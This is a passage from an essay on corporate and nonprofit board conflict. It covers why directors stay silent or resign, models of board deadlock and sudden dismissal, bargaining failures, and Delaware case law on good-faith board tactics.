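Losing a good director might cause trouble because the board then supervises management less well, or the director might have left because they saw trouble coming. To tell these explanations apart, Fahlenbrach and colleagues used 124 cases in which an independent director had died. A death removes a director just as suddenly, but the director has not chosen to leave. If losing a director caused bad events, those events should have become more common after deaths too, but the researchers found no significant increase. They concluded that directors probably leave because they expect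 bad news.

The test is clever but not conclusive, because with only 124 deaths it could easily miss a moderate effect. The differences in the table are also modest, and roughly four in five surprise departures had none of the listed events in the following year. A surprise departure is therefore a weak warning about any particular company, though such departures are good evidence about how directors behave in general.

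These directors' intentions are less clear. The researchers suggest that they left to protect their reputations or avoid extra work, neither of which serves the company. They cite a 2009 survey in which 26% of directors who had resigned or planned to do so mentioned personal liability and reputation. Some of the others may have argued privately for months before leaving. Directors' own explanations don't help much, because other research that Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite found that directors generally don't give the true reason. *The Sound of Silence* (2024) describes cases in which a company's official disclosures did not mention a disagreement with a departing director or officer, despite strong evidence of one.

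Whatever the motive, a quiet exit makes the board look more united. Any remaining director with the same doubts also loses a possible ally, and may never know it. Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that independent directors may leave when the company most needs their experience, while directors who work there have strong reasons to stay and fix the problem. They suggest structuring directors' pay so that leaving before bad news costs them more.

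### Disagreement that builds up

All of these pressures can silence well-intentioned directors, and most do so without resolving their doubts. The chief executive hears no objections and carries on, so the directors may find more reasons for concern while each still thinks the others are satisfied. This could help explain why some boards act suddenly after a long silence.

*Set up for a Fall* provides some evidence for this from surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and directors between 2001 and 2007. Chief executives who received a lot of flattery and agreement were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. Poor performance could then persist, which may have made their dismissal more likely. People who avoided small disagreements may therefore have contributed to a much larger one, although directors may have been reacting to the poor results rather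 than to years of unspoken doubt.

Disagreement does not always accumulate, because events may show that the chief executive was right, or the doubters may leave. Some silence is also healthy. A director who asks a question, gets a good answer and votes yes has no hidden disagreement, and Karnofsky wants directors to stay out of the way on most matters. Many directors in the same circumstances would be quiet whatever their intentions, so a quiet board is not always evidence that well-intentioned people avoid fights.

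Good intentions may strengthen some of these pressures. A director who cares about the organisation has more reason to worry about harming it with a false accusation or a public row. Such a director might keep quiet for longer than a selfish one with money at stake, but the doubt would remain, and the silence would not mean that the directors had settled the matter.

Researchers could test whether good intentions or circumstances keep boards quiet by asking directors for their views anonymously before each important vote. If good intentions do, directors on quiet boards should have few serious doubts, or should have already discussed and resolved them. If circumstances do, the anonymous answers should contain many doubts that nobody raises in the meeting. Researchers could also follow people who sit on several boards. Someone who speaks freely on one board and never on another presumably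 has much the same character on both, so the boards or the issues before them would have to explain the difference.

A randomised trial would be better still. Westphal suggests that directors write down a strategy's strengths and weaknesses anonymously, and that the group's leader then read them aloud. Researchers could assign this procedure to some boards and not to others. If directors who used it raised many more objections, circumstances would account for much of the silence, since the procedure doesn't change anyone's motives. By following all the boards for several years, researchers could also learn whether those that air their doubts early have fewer forced dismissals and lawsuits, or only have their fights sooner.

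## How does disagreement become a hard contest?

A board can disagree for years without anyone using formal power. A disagreement ends in a removal or a lawsuit only if at least one side decides that fighting is better than talking more, waiting longer or losing a vote. Both selfish and well-intentioned directors can easily reach that conclusion. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have described several ways this can happen, but much of their work is about groups other than boards or covers only one step between a disagreement and a removal.

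### When an argument about the work becomes personal

Task conflict is disagreement about what to do, and relationship conflict is personal friction and distrust. A director who thinks a product launch is premature has a task conflict with the chief executive. If the chief executive starts to see the director as timid, and the director starts to see the chief executive as reckless, they also have a relationship conflict, which new facts about the launch may not settle.

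Studies of work groups show that disagreement about the work and personal conflict usually occur together. De Wit's thesis, *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (2013), reprints a 2012 meta-analysis by de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn that pooled 116 studies of 8,880 groups. It found an average correlation of 0.52 between the two kinds of conflict, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.69 to 0.93, so some groups evidently argue a good deal about their work without falling out. One explanation for the usual pattern is that people hear a challenge to their opinion as a judgement on their competence. People who already dislike each other may also find more to disagree about, and the correlation alone can't show which kind of conflict came first.

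Disagreement about who does what, which researchers call process conflict, correlated even more closely with personal friction, at 0.67. De Wit suggests that people may take the assignment of tasks as a sign of how much the group respects them. Boards have many such arguments, for example over who sits on a committee or who sees a document first. On this evidence, these may be at least as likely to turn personal as arguments about strategy, even though they seem minor by comparison.

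It is less clear whether task conflict harms a group's work. A 2003 meta-analysis put its correlation with team performance at −0.23, but the 2012 one put it at −0.01, which is practically zero. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, a 2026 update by Yuan, Yin and Sun, again found a negative relationship, but one that varied considerably between settings. In the 2012 data, task conflict was more favourably related to performance in top management teams, and in studies where it overlapped little with relationship conflict. Boards resemble top management teams more than production crews, so these averages don't give directors a reason to stop arguing about strategy.

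Directors themselves describe a similar change. For *Conflict and Tension in the Boardroom* (Kakabadse, Kakabadse and colleagues), researchers at Henley Business School interviewed 35 people from British boardrooms, including eleven chairs, ten chief executives and seven company secretaries. Most of them thought "tension" was necessary and "conflict" was destructive. This is partly true by definition, because they used "tension" for disagreements that a board resolves and "conflict" for those it doesn't. More usefully, they said that tension could become conflict very quickly, usually when somebody felt attacked or caught out, and that this was more likely if the board had left earlier disagreements unresolved or if there was no middle position to find.

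In one of those accounts, a business problem leads directly to doubts about the chief executive's job. A senior independent director, who acts as a check on the chair, explained that when the same problems keep coming up, outside directors begin to wonder whether the executives are "not on top of the business". The directors then ask harder questions, and the executives feel threatened. The directors' doubts are reasonable given the repeated bad news, and the executives are right that their competence is now in question, so the tension arises without any change in anyone's motives.

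Kakabadse and colleagues also found that most interviewees regarded a formal vote as a last resort when a board could not otherwise agree. On such a board, calling a vote escalates the dispute, even though the law treats voting as the ordinary way to decide. Interviewees blamed conflict on personality clashes more than anything else, whereas the same group's earlier research had found that boards mostly clash over the organisation's purpose and what gives it an advantage. Both findings may be right, since directors who disagree about purpose for long enough may come to see the disagreement as a problem with each other.

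### Why directors may keep a chief executive nobody wants

A board can also get stuck without anyone being angry. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which directors can all agree that a candidate is better than the current chief executive and still vote to keep the incumbent.

The board in the model votes twice. At each vote, one alternative candidate replaces the incumbent if more than half of the directors agree. Every candidate has a quality *v*, drawn at random between 0 and 1, which all the directors value. Candidates also come in types, such as an insider or someone with a history of selling off divisions. A director who favours a candidate's type gets an extra benefit *b* from having that person in charge. A new candidate is a given director's favourite type with probability *p*. The board is diverse in the sense that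 no type is the favourite of a majority. Directors put weight *δ* on the period after the second vote relative to the period before it.

In the second vote, only a minority can favour either candidate's type, so directors who care only about quality cast the deciding votes, and the better candidate wins. When directors first vote, they know that a later candidate of their favourite type will get the job only by being better than whoever already has it. If the job-holder's quality is *v*, the chance of that is 1 − *v*. Appointing somebody good now therefore makes it harder for each director to get their favourite type later.

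At the first vote, a director who favours neither candidate's type expects a total benefit of

*v* + *δ*[(1 + *v*²)/2 + (1 − *v*)*pb*]

from choosing a chief executive of quality *v*. The first term is the quality the company gets now. Inside the brackets, the first part is the quality it can expect after the second vote, and the second part is the director's expected benefit from getting a favourite type. A better chief executive raises the first two and lowers the third. Comparing an incumbent of quality *v*₀ with a better alternative of quality *v*₁, the director votes to keep the worse one whenever

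*pb* ≥ 1/*δ* + (*v*₀ + *v*₁)/2

As an invented example, suppose the incumbent's quality is 0.2, the alternative's is 0.6, *p* is 0.2, *b* is 4 and *δ* is 4. The left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.65, so the condition holds. The director expects 4.84 from keeping the incumbent and 4.60 from appointing the alternative. Directors who favour neither type make the same calculation, so the board keeps a chief executive whom every director may consider worse than the alternative.

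The condition is hard to meet. In this example, getting a favourite type is worth four times the difference between the worst possible chief executive and the best. On a board of five, *p* cannot exceed 0.2 in the model, so directors have to care much more about the kind of leader than about competence for deadlock to occur. They also have to care about the future, because with the same *p* and *b*, deadlock is impossible if *δ* is below 1.25. This is why Donaldson and colleagues argue that long tenure can make deadlock worse. The greater dissent among second-term directors in China fits this argument, although a simpler explanation is that they don't face reappointment.

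The model does not require bad faith. The extra benefit *b* could be a private reward, but Donaldson and colleagues say it could equally reflect a reasonable difference of opinion. A director may sincerely believe that only a certain kind of leader can save the organisation, and so see a vote for a merely competent candidate of another kind as giving up the chance of a much better one.

Under the same condition, directors may replace a good chief executive with a worse one who will be easier to remove. Donaldson and colleagues call this anti-deadlock, and suggest it may be why some boards dismiss a chief executive before they have found a successor. With a weak interim leader, or none, every faction can still hope to get its way. In the model, deadlock and abrupt dismissal have the same cause, though they look like opposite failures.

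Uber's 2017 search for a chief executive is their main example. According to Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards*, the company went months without one, although everyone seemed to agree that any candidate would be better than none. Meg Whitman, a leading candidate, withdrew because she thought the board "was still too fractured". Some people reportedly believed that Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive and still a director, preferred a weak successor so that he could return. The case fits the model, but Uber's directors had a great deal of money and personal history at stake, so it is weak evidence of how disinterested directors behave.

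Deadlock is not yet a hard contest, because nobody has used power against anyone, but a director who can't win the vote on the chief executive can try to change who votes. In Donaldson and colleagues' model, a board never deadlocks if a majority share the same favourite type of candidate, and directors who expect to join such a majority stop blocking good candidates. They therefore conclude that shareholders should let sitting directors have some say over new appointments. The same logic makes each new seat, and each removal, more valuable to a faction on a divided board. *Deadlock on the Board*, an earlier version by Donaldson, Piacentino and Malenko, suggests that chief executives may also gain from division, and may even appoint directors biased against them, because a deadlocked board cannot dismiss anybody.

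Surveys suggest that boards often get stuck. Donaldson and colleagues cite a 2014 report in which 67% of directors said their board had been unable to decide some issues, and 30% had faced a dispute that threatened the company's survival. Those figures cover directors' whole careers and every kind of motive, so they don't show how many boards were stuck for the reason the model describes.

### Silence, then sudden action

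Fear of the consequences of dissent can keep a board inactive for a long time, and that inactivity can end abruptly. Vincent Warther's *Board Effectiveness and Board Dissent* (1998) models a board whose management can eject directors who oppose it. A director who votes against the chief executive is safe if the vote succeeds but may be removed if it fails. Directors therefore side with management unless the news is bad enough that they expect others to join them, so the board looks passive except in a crisis.

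A simple example, not Warther's own calculation, illustrates how sharp the change can be. Suppose a board has six outside directors and a chief executive who also votes, so removing the chief executive takes four votes. A director who wants to act needs the support of at least three of the other five outside directors. If each director considers a failed attempt four times as bad as a successful one is good, acting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 80%.

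If each colleague independently has a 60% chance of sharing the director's doubts, and everyone with doubts would act on them, the chance that at least three do so is 68%. That is too low, so all the doubters vote with the chief executive. If more bad news raises the 60% to 70%, the chance of enough allies rises to 84%, and every doubter is willing to vote for removal. The board goes from no visible dissent to an average of about four votes for dismissal, although each director's opinion has barely moved. This change depends on the doubters expecting each other to act. If each expects the rest to stay quiet, even much worse news may not lead them to vote for removal.

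A director who cares about the organisation may fear losing the seat because the board would then lose one of the few people prepared to challenge the chief executive. On a nonprofit board the risk of losing the seat comes from colleagues, and at Allegro it came from the chief executive's stockholder votes.

Directors can lower the risk by approaching one colleague at a time. Each conversation tells them more about how the vote would go, but it also makes a leak more likely. Once they know they have a majority, they have little reason to wait, and a delay gives the news more time to leak. The chief executive may know nothing of these talks until then, as at Allegro. Such a removal looks like a plot to someone who knows only about the last day, even if the directors spent most of the preceding months hesitating.

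Warther's model and the deadlock model both explain why a board might tolerate a poor chief executive, but they predict different responses to worsening performance. In Warther's model, more bad news makes removal more likely. In the deadlock model, if the available alternative stays the same, a worse incumbent can make directors *more* inclined to wait, because that incumbent will be easier to replace later. Researchers could use this difference to find out which mechanism is at work on a given set of boards, provided they could observe the alternatives directors had in mind.

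### Why the two sides may fail to make a deal

Even when directors know they want a change, a negotiated departure is usually less damaging for everyone than a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries go to war when there should normally be a settlement that both sides prefer, since war destroys things they both value. Applying his answer to a boardroom is an analogy, because he wrote about states.

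In the basic argument, two sides dispute something worth 1. The first side would win a fight with probability *w*, and fighting would take *c*₁ from the first side and *c*₂ from the second, whoever won. The first side prefers any share above *w* − *c*₁ to fighting, and the second prefers to settle as long as the first side's share is below *w* + *c*₂. If *w* is 0.6 and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 0.1, both sides do better with any settlement that gives the first side between 0.5 and 0.7 than with a fight. Fearon gave three reasons why reasonable parties might still fail to reach such a settlement.

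Private information is one reason disagreement becomes a hard contest. The directors know how many votes they have, and the chief executive knows how many employees or investors would resist a dismissal. Each side has a reason to exaggerate, so neither can simply believe the other. Directors may also be unable to reveal their best evidence because it came from employees who would suffer if the chief executive knew who had talked. The chief executive may then refuse a deal that would look sensible to someone who had seen all the evidence.

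Disagreement can also become a hard contest when the two sides can't trust each other's promises. Both may be sincere and still have good reason to doubt what the other will want in a year. A chief executive may sincerely offer to share more information and accept closer supervision, but once the crisis has passed and the directors have lost their majority, nothing may hold the chief executive to that offer. Likewise, if the directors promise that an honest account of past mistakes won't lead to dismissal, the chief executive has to consider what they will do after hearing it.

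The third reason is that some things, such as a chief executive's job, are hard to divide. Fearon thought this explained fewer wars than the other two reasons, because states can usually add something else to the bargain. Boards often can too, for example by agreeing a leaving date, separating the jobs of chair and chief executive, or paying severance. These compromises work less well if the quarrel is about who should control a particular decision in the next few months, or if a director thinks that paying for a quiet exit would misuse the organisation's money.

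Boards differ from countries in ways that can make a settlement easier or harder. Directors can write a contract and ask a judge to enforce it, which should make their promises easier to trust than promises between countries, which have no court above them. But directors can have different aims, so a deal that suits three of them may not suit the fourth. Directors who care about the organisation also treat the damage a fight would do to it as their own loss, which leaves more room for a settlement, though they may believe that giving way would do more damage.

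### The advantage of moving first

Promises are hardest to trust when surprise is valuable. Suppose that one side in Fearon's argument would win with probability *f* if it moved first, but only *s* if the other side did. A settlement that neither would want to break exists only if

*f* − *s* ≤ *c*₁ + *c*₂

Suppose a fight would cost each side 0.1 of what is at stake, and one side puts its chance of winning at 0.8 while the other puts that same chance at 0.3. The estimates differ by 0.5, which is more than the total cost of 0.2, so no settlement would look better than fighting to both sides. A side that doesn't want a fight may still start one if it thinks waiting would let the other side dictate the outcome.

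Directors act pre-emptively when they use their power now because they expect to lose the ability to use it later. A sympathetic director's term may be ending, or the chief executive may seem to be gathering votes to replace someone. The chief executive may also be acting defensively. A chief executive who hears that directors have been meeting privately has a reason to look for allies, and the directors may take this as proof that they were right to worry.

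Directors planning a removal then have to decide whether to warn the chief executive. In an invented example, a surprise vote has a 0.95 probability of passing, because the chief executive has no time to persuade anyone. But employees and investors are also unprepared, so if the vote passes, the removal has only a 0.40 probability of lasting. A warning gives the chief executive time to lobby, which lowers the probability of passing to 0.50. If the vote still passes, the removal has a 0.80 probability of lasting, because the board has heard the other side and prepared a successor.

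| Outcome | With surprise | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| The vote fails | 5% | 50% |
| The vote passes but the removal is reversed | 57% | 10% |
| The removal lasts | 38% | 40% |

Surprise succeeds 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of the time, and a warning succeeds 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% of the time. But suppose the directors wrongly believe that a surprise removal is as likely to last as any other, and put its chance of lasting at 0.80 instead of 0.40. Surprise then seems to succeed 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the time, almost twice as often as a warning, so they choose it. They are trying to do the right thing and their arithmetic is correct, but they have misjudged how people outside the boardroom will react.

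Directors can easily make that mistake because they can count votes on a small board fairly accurately but may rarely talk to the employees and investors who decide whether a removal lasts. Even a small mistake can make surprise look better. In this example, it does so once directors estimate the 0.40 at more than about 0.42.

Directors who compare only the two options' chances of success would miss most of the difference between them, because the options also fail differently. If a vote fails after a warning, the directors who called it may lose their seats, but the organisation keeps the leader it had. A reversed removal means two changes of leadership with a public struggle in between. In the example, this happens 57% of the time with surprise and 10% of the time with a warning.

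In another case, dismissing a chief executive without warning could easily be the better choice. The surprise dismissal at Allegro lasted, whereas OpenAI's chief executive returned within days of his in 2023. A chief executive who might destroy records or take staff away is also more dangerous after a warning. Directors need an honest estimate of what will happen after the vote, but secrecy makes this the hardest part of the decision to check.

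### When the issue is a moral one

Bargaining depends on people being willing to trade one thing for another. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis found that people are less willing to cooperate over issues they see as matters of right and wrong. In *Moral Conviction* (2005), they distinguished seeing an issue this way from holding a strong opinion about it. Someone may care intensely about a tax rule without thinking that opponents of it are immoral.

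In several studies, people with stronger moral convictions wanted more social and physical distance from those who disagreed with them. In the last study, groups had to work out a procedure for resolving a disagreement. When members disagreed about an issue they held moral convictions on, they showed less goodwill and cooperation and had more trouble producing one. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for other aspects of attitude strength.

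The result about procedures matters most for boards. Directors who disagree on substance can usually still agree to take a vote, commission an outside review or wait three months. But if they see the issue as moral, they may judge each of these steps by its likely outcome. A delay that seems neutral to one director will seem to another like allowing harm to continue. The directors then argue about the rules for making the decision, and they may have no way to settle the dispute except by using their formal powers.

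None of the subjects were directors. Directors know they will have to work together again, they have legal duties, and many have long experience of losing arguments politely, all of which may weaken the effect. Their decisions also have real consequences, which may strengthen it. It is reasonable to expect some effect on boards that exist to serve a cause, but these experiments are not a reliable guide to its size.

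Moral conviction also makes some common advice for calming a tense board less reliable. Kakabadse and colleagues recommend reminding directors of their "higher purpose", which should help when they are defending their pride or territory. When they disagree about what that purpose requires, the reminder may only convince each of them that compromise would be wrong.

### What keeps disagreements from escalating

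The best direct evidence on calming these disputes concerns the chair. *Too Unsafe to Monitor?* combines video recordings of board meetings in Australia with a survey in the Netherlands. In 2013 and 2014, five member-owned financial organisations in Australia (three credit unions, a pension fund and a health insurer) asked the researchers to review their boards. The researchers filmed more than seventeen hours of discussion across seven meetings and interviewed 39 outside directors and five executives. They found sixteen disagreements with the chief executive that lasted at least a minute, averaging eight minutes and twenty seconds.

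They rated each episode on how intense the disagreement was, how much the chair involved other directors, and how much those directors kept asking the chief executive for information. Questioning largely stopped in five of the seven most intense episodes, but in only one of the other nine. Among the twelve episodes of at least medium intensity, it largely stopped in four of the six where the chair did little to involve others, and in one of the six where the chair did more.

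On one board, the chair disputed the chief executive's explanation for poor results. The directors argued with each other, two of them visibly withdrew, and after almost half an hour they had decided nothing. A colleague described this chair as "a bulldozer". On another board, the chief executive wanted to appoint a controversial consultant. The chair kept summarising what people had said and gave no personal view until halfway through. Everyone took part, and after 24 minutes they agreed on what to do.

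The comparison is suggestive, but all six episodes with little involvement from the chair came from the same two boards. Something else about those boards, such as an old quarrel or a difficult chief executive, could have caused both the poor chairing and the poor discussion. A chair who stayed silent did no better than one who dominated, so stepping back does not seem to be enough.

The Dutch survey covered 310 outside directors on 64 boards. Directors rated how often they disagreed with the chief executive, how far the chair invited and listened to their views, and how safe they felt speaking up. The chief executives rated how actively each director monitored management. On boards whose chairs scored one standard deviation below average for inviting views, each extra point of disagreement on a seven-point scale went with about 0.9 points less monitoring, while monitoring hardly changed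 on boards whose chairs scored one standard deviation above average. Psychological safety, meaning directors' confidence that the board won't embarrass or punish them for speaking, seemed to explain much of the difference.

The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't establish that good chairing came first. Boards volunteered for it, and the estimate for the path through psychological safety was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.86. The boards were also calm, with average scores of 2.6 out of 7 for disagreement with the chief executive and 6.2 out of 7 for psychological safety. The study measures whether directors keep asking questions during ordinary disagreements, so it gives little support for the conclusion that a good chair could have prevented a struggle over control.

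Still, continued questioning should weaken two of the mechanisms described earlier. Directors who can challenge the chief executive without causing offense are less likely to turn a task conflict into a personal one, and directors who hear each other's doubts don't have to guess how many allies they have. Open discussion may not reduce dismissals, because a board could discover sooner that most of its members want a new chief executive. The dismissal would then come with more warning and probably surprise fewer people.

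The Henley interviews add some practical methods. Chairs can acknowledge an objection and have it minuted even if the board rejects it, and they can adjourn when tempers rise. One company secretary seated two hostile directors side by side so that they couldn't make eye contact, and said they never had a row. Interviewees thought boards should settle personal clashes privately and disagreements about strategy in the meeting. Private talks can calm a dispute, but directors can also use them to form a majority without the others' knowledge. Another company secretary recalled discovering that directors had arranged an apparently polite meeting beforehand in the pub.

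Good chairing helps less with deadlock or promises that nobody can trust, because those problems arise even among directors who communicate perfectly. Solving them requires rules that change what directors can gain by blocking or by moving first. Donaldson and colleagues point out that slow procedures can be useful because they make it harder to install a weak interim leader for tactical reasons. Requiring notice before any vote to remove the chief executive would similarly prevent surprise votes. It would also give a dangerous chief executive time to do damage, so founders would have to decide which risk worries them more, preferably before they know who will be on which side.

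## What does the law ask of directors who fight in good faith?

When directors use formal power against somebody, that person can ask a judge to undo the decision. *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc* (McCormick, 2022) describes a rule, going back to the legal scholar Adolf Berle, under which Delaware judges test what directors did twice, first for legal authority and then for fairness. Directors who followed the statute and the bylaws can therefore still lose if the judge finds that they acted unfairly. Selfish motives can be enough to lose a case at this second stage, but directors with honest motives can lose too.

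### Good faith and bad decisions

Judges leave most board decisions alone under the business judgment rule, and that ordinarily includes a decision to dismiss the chief executive. Moore (1985), in *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co.*, defined the rule as a presumption that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a challenger rebuts that presumption, the judge asks only whether the decision had some rational business purpose, not whether it was wise.

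In 2006, the Delaware Supreme Court clarified the meaning of good faith when it ruled on a stockholder challenge to the $130 million severance package that Disney's directors had given Michael Ovitz, the company's former president. The directors won, and Morris James' *Disney Ruling Affirmed* (2006) reports that the court considered their decisions "protected business judgments". The Lipton Archive's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Disney Case the Business Judgement Rule Prevails* (2006) explains that the court recognised two kinds of bad faith: intending to do harm, and consciously disregarding one's responsibilities. Deciding with too little information or discussion is neither, even if it is grossly negligent. A grossly negligent director may still breach a separate duty of care, but many companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for that.

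Later the same year, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the court decided that good faith is part of the duty of loyalty, not a separate duty. The case concerned the directors of a bank whose employees had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors are liable for this kind of failure only if they completely failed to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or consciously failed to oversee the one they had. Few plaintiffs can prove either, but the rule means directors can breach their duty of loyalty by doing nothing. A director who suspects that the chief executive is hiding something serious, and deliberately avoids finding out, may face more legal risk than one who starts a fight on poor evidence.

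### When a board may use force

Judges trust directors less when they fight a bid for control, because the directors may be protecting their own positions. The directors of Unocal, an oil company, fought such a bid in April 1985. Mesa Petroleum already owned about 13% of Unocal's shares and offered $54 each in cash for another 37%, which would have given it a bare majority. Mesa planned to give the remaining stockholders securities that it also valued at $54 but that Unocal called junk bonds. A stockholder who thought $54 was too low might have sold anyway, for fear of ending up with those securities.

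Thirteen of Unocal's fourteen directors met for nine and a half hours to consider Mesa's bid. Their bankers advised that a sale of the whole company should bring in more than $60 a share. The eight independent directors then met separately and recommended rejecting the bid. Two days later the board approved a counteroffer. If Mesa acquired the 37% it was bidding for, Unocal would buy the remaining 49% for debt securities worth $72 a share. The directors excluded Mesa from this offer because buying Mesa's shares would have meant buying fewer from the stockholders they wanted to protect.

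A lower court ruled that Unocal could not treat one stockholder worse than the rest. Moore and the other Supreme Court judges reversed that ruling, holding that the directors had the "power and duty" to oppose a bid they saw as harmful. But the business judgment rule would protect the directors only if they showed that they had reasonable grounds for believing the company was in danger and that their response was reasonable in relation to the threat. They could establish reasonable grounds through good faith and a reasonable investigation. Approval by a majority of independent directors strengthened their case, but even a sincere board could not use "any Draconian means available".

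### A sincere board that lost

Three years later, Allen (1988), in *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation*, had to decide whether an honest board could use its power to defeat a stockholder vote. Blasius, which had bought 9.1% of Atlas, wanted the company to borrow heavily and sell assets to give stockholders at least $35 million in cash and $125 million in debt securities. On December 30, 1987, Blasius began a campaign to enlarge Atlas's board from seven directors to fifteen, the maximum under its charter, and to fill the new seats with its own nominees. If a majority of stockholders had agreed, the eight new directors could have outvoted the existing seven.

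Atlas's directors had a regular meeting planned for January 6, but they met by telephone on December 31 and added two directors of their own choosing. That made nine, so Blasius could fill at most six more seats. They didn't discuss the merits of Blasius's plan. Their bankers didn't report on it until the January meeting, when they warned that it could bankrupt the company.

Blasius had some evidence for its argument that the directors simply wanted to keep their power. When it first disclosed its stake in October, Atlas's chief executive wrote in his diary that "we must dilute these people down". Allen found that the directors' main purpose was clearly to stop stockholders from electing a new majority. But he concluded, on balance, that they did this because they reasonably feared that Blasius's plan would do great harm. After hearing the evidence, he was inclined to think the plan unsound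 himself.

Allen cancelled the appointments anyway. He reasoned that judges can defer to honest and competent directors about how to use the company's property, but that this dispute was about who had the authority to choose the directors. Directors are the stockholders' agents, and agents can't have the final say on how far their principals may control them. Atlas's board had enough time to make its case to the stockholders and could have spent company money doing so. Allen called the enlargement an "unintended violation of the duty of loyalty".

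He did not ban every such act. In one of his examples, a buyer is about to gain 51% of a company through a coercive offer when the board finds somebody willing to pay all the stockholders more. He thought the board might be justified in issuing enough new shares to stop the first buyer from blocking the better deal. Directors who acted mainly to defeat a vote would need a compelling justification of this kind, which Atlas's directors lacked.

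By the time Allen ruled in July 1988, Blasius had lost the vote. Each of its proposals fell about 45,000 shares short of the 1,486,293 it needed in the count certified that March, which Allen upheld. The directors kept control by persuading stockholders, as Allen thought they should have done from the start, and didn't need the extra seats. They could not have known this in December, because the final margin was only about 1.5% of the shares.

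### Breaking a deadlock at UIP

The parties in *Coster v. UIP* had known each other for years. Steven Schwat and Wout Coster each owned half of UIP, a property services company in Washington. After learning he had leukemia, Coster tried to sell his half to two executives, but he died in 2015 before they agreed on terms. His widow, Marion Coster, inherited the shares. She was short of money and wanted the company to buy her out, though no agreement required it to. Her valuation put the company at about $7.3 million, while the directors' put it at $123,869.

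In 2018 Marion Coster called two stockholder meetings to elect new directors. She and Schwat blocked each other's motions, so the existing directors (Schwat and two executives) stayed in office. She then asked the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, to appoint a custodian with full authority over the company, UIP. UIP depended on contracts that its clients might be able to end if a custodian took charge. The directors responded by selling a third of the company for about $41,290 to Peter Bonnell, a fellow director whom the owners had long promised a stake. The sale reduced Coster's share from a half to a third, which ended the deadlock and her case for a custodian.

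After a trial, the Court of Chancery upheld the sale because the price and the way the directors had set it were fair. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2021 because a sale at a fair price could still have been a way to weaken Coster's vote. It told the lower court to cancel the sale if the directors had acted for inequitable reasons. That rule came from *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), in which a board had lawfully moved the date and place of an annual meeting to obstruct its opponents. If UIP's directors had acted honestly but mainly to thwart Coster's vote, they would still need a compelling justification under *Blasius*.

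McCormick considered it a problem that the directors wanted to take away Coster's leverage, but found that they also wanted to keep Bonnell, protect the contracts, and carry out a succession plan that Coster's husband had favoured. The form of the sale supported their account. They could have ended the deadlock by issuing a single new share, and giving it to Schwat would have given him control. Instead they sold a third of the company to Bonnell, who had sometimes disagreed with Schwat and could side with Coster in future. However, Bonnell and Schwat were friends, and had seemed to work together in the earlier negotiations with Coster's husband. McCormick concluded that the rule from *Schnell* applied only if directors lacked any good-faith basis for what they did, and upheld the sale again.

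Seitz (2023), in *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc*, affirmed that decision and combined the tests from *Schnell*, *Blasius* and *Unocal*. The *Blasius* test had proved hard to use, because a board that needed a compelling justification nearly always lost, and judges had therefore found ways to avoid requiring one. The combined test applies when directors interfere with the election of directors, or with a stockholder vote in a contest for control. The directors have to prove two things:

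1. They faced a real threat to an important corporate interest or to a significant corporate benefit. The threat must not be a pretext, and their motives must not be selfish or disloyal. They can't rely on the argument that they know better than the stockholders what is good for them.
2. Their response was reasonable in relation to the threat and went no further than necessary. It must not deprive stockholders of their vote or coerce them into voting a particular way.

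Seitz agreed that UIP's directors had met both requirements. Coster could still form a majority with either of the other two owners, so the sale had not shut her out. Coster objected that the directors could simply have opposed the custodian in court, and that Bonnell had never threatened to leave. She also argued that Schwat and Bonnell themselves controlled many of the contracts supposedly at risk. The court had seen only extracts from those contracts, and the extracts didn't clearly support her. It would also overturn findings of fact by the trial judge, McCormick, only if they were clearly wrong. McCormick had acknowledged that many of the questions in the case were close.

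### Honest motives and hard tactics

These judgments are good evidence against the diagnostic version of the assumption, that an open fight means someone is acting in bad faith. Judges found that all three boards had acted in good faith, although Unocal's had excluded a stockholder from an offer, Atlas's had enlarged itself to defeat a vote, and UIP's had diluted a half owner. The Unocal and UIP directors also had to justify their actions, so those findings are stronger evidence than a ruling that left the usual presumption in place. Losing in court doesn't prove bad faith either, since a judge cancelled the Atlas appointments despite finding that the directors had acted in good faith.

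The findings have limits as evidence. Allen noted that any conclusion about directors' subjective good faith is usually open to dispute, and the Supreme Court in 2021 listed facts from which a judge could have concluded that UIP's directors acted inequitably. Like the Market Basket judgment, the cases also contain more evidence about the boards than about their opponents. Moore counted Mesa's reputation for greenmail (buying shares in a company to pressure it into buying them back at a premium) as part of the threat to Unocal.

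Seitz cites other cases that help show which tactics are acceptable. A loyal board may dilute even a controlling stockholder, as Laster wrote in the Allegro case, and CBS's directors tried to do so in 2018. But in *Pell v. Kill*, a board facing a contested election cut the number of seats up for election from three to one, and the judge blocked the change even assuming the directors were not selfish. In *Bäcker v. Palisades*, directors lost because they had deceived a colleague to get a quorum, although they may have followed all of the company's formal rules. Directors who plan to surprise a chief executive are therefore probably safer keeping quiet about their plan than lying about the purpose of a meeting.

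The combined test ordinarily doesn't apply to a vote to dismiss the chief executive, because the vote doesn't interfere with anything stockholders are entitled to vote on. Courts scrutinize directors much more closely if they go on to change the size of the board or issue shares to protect their majority.

### Duties to a mission

Allen's argument in *Blasius* depends on stockholders who can elect directors, and a nonprofit has none. Nonprofit directors' legal duties are otherwise similar to those of company directors. LegalTech News explains that most of Delaware's corporation law also applies to nonprofits, and that judges measure nonprofit directors' conduct by standards from for-profit cases. The directors must inform themselves and put the organisation's interests before their own. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, they owe these duties to the charitable mission, even one as vague as developing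 technology for the benefit of humankind.

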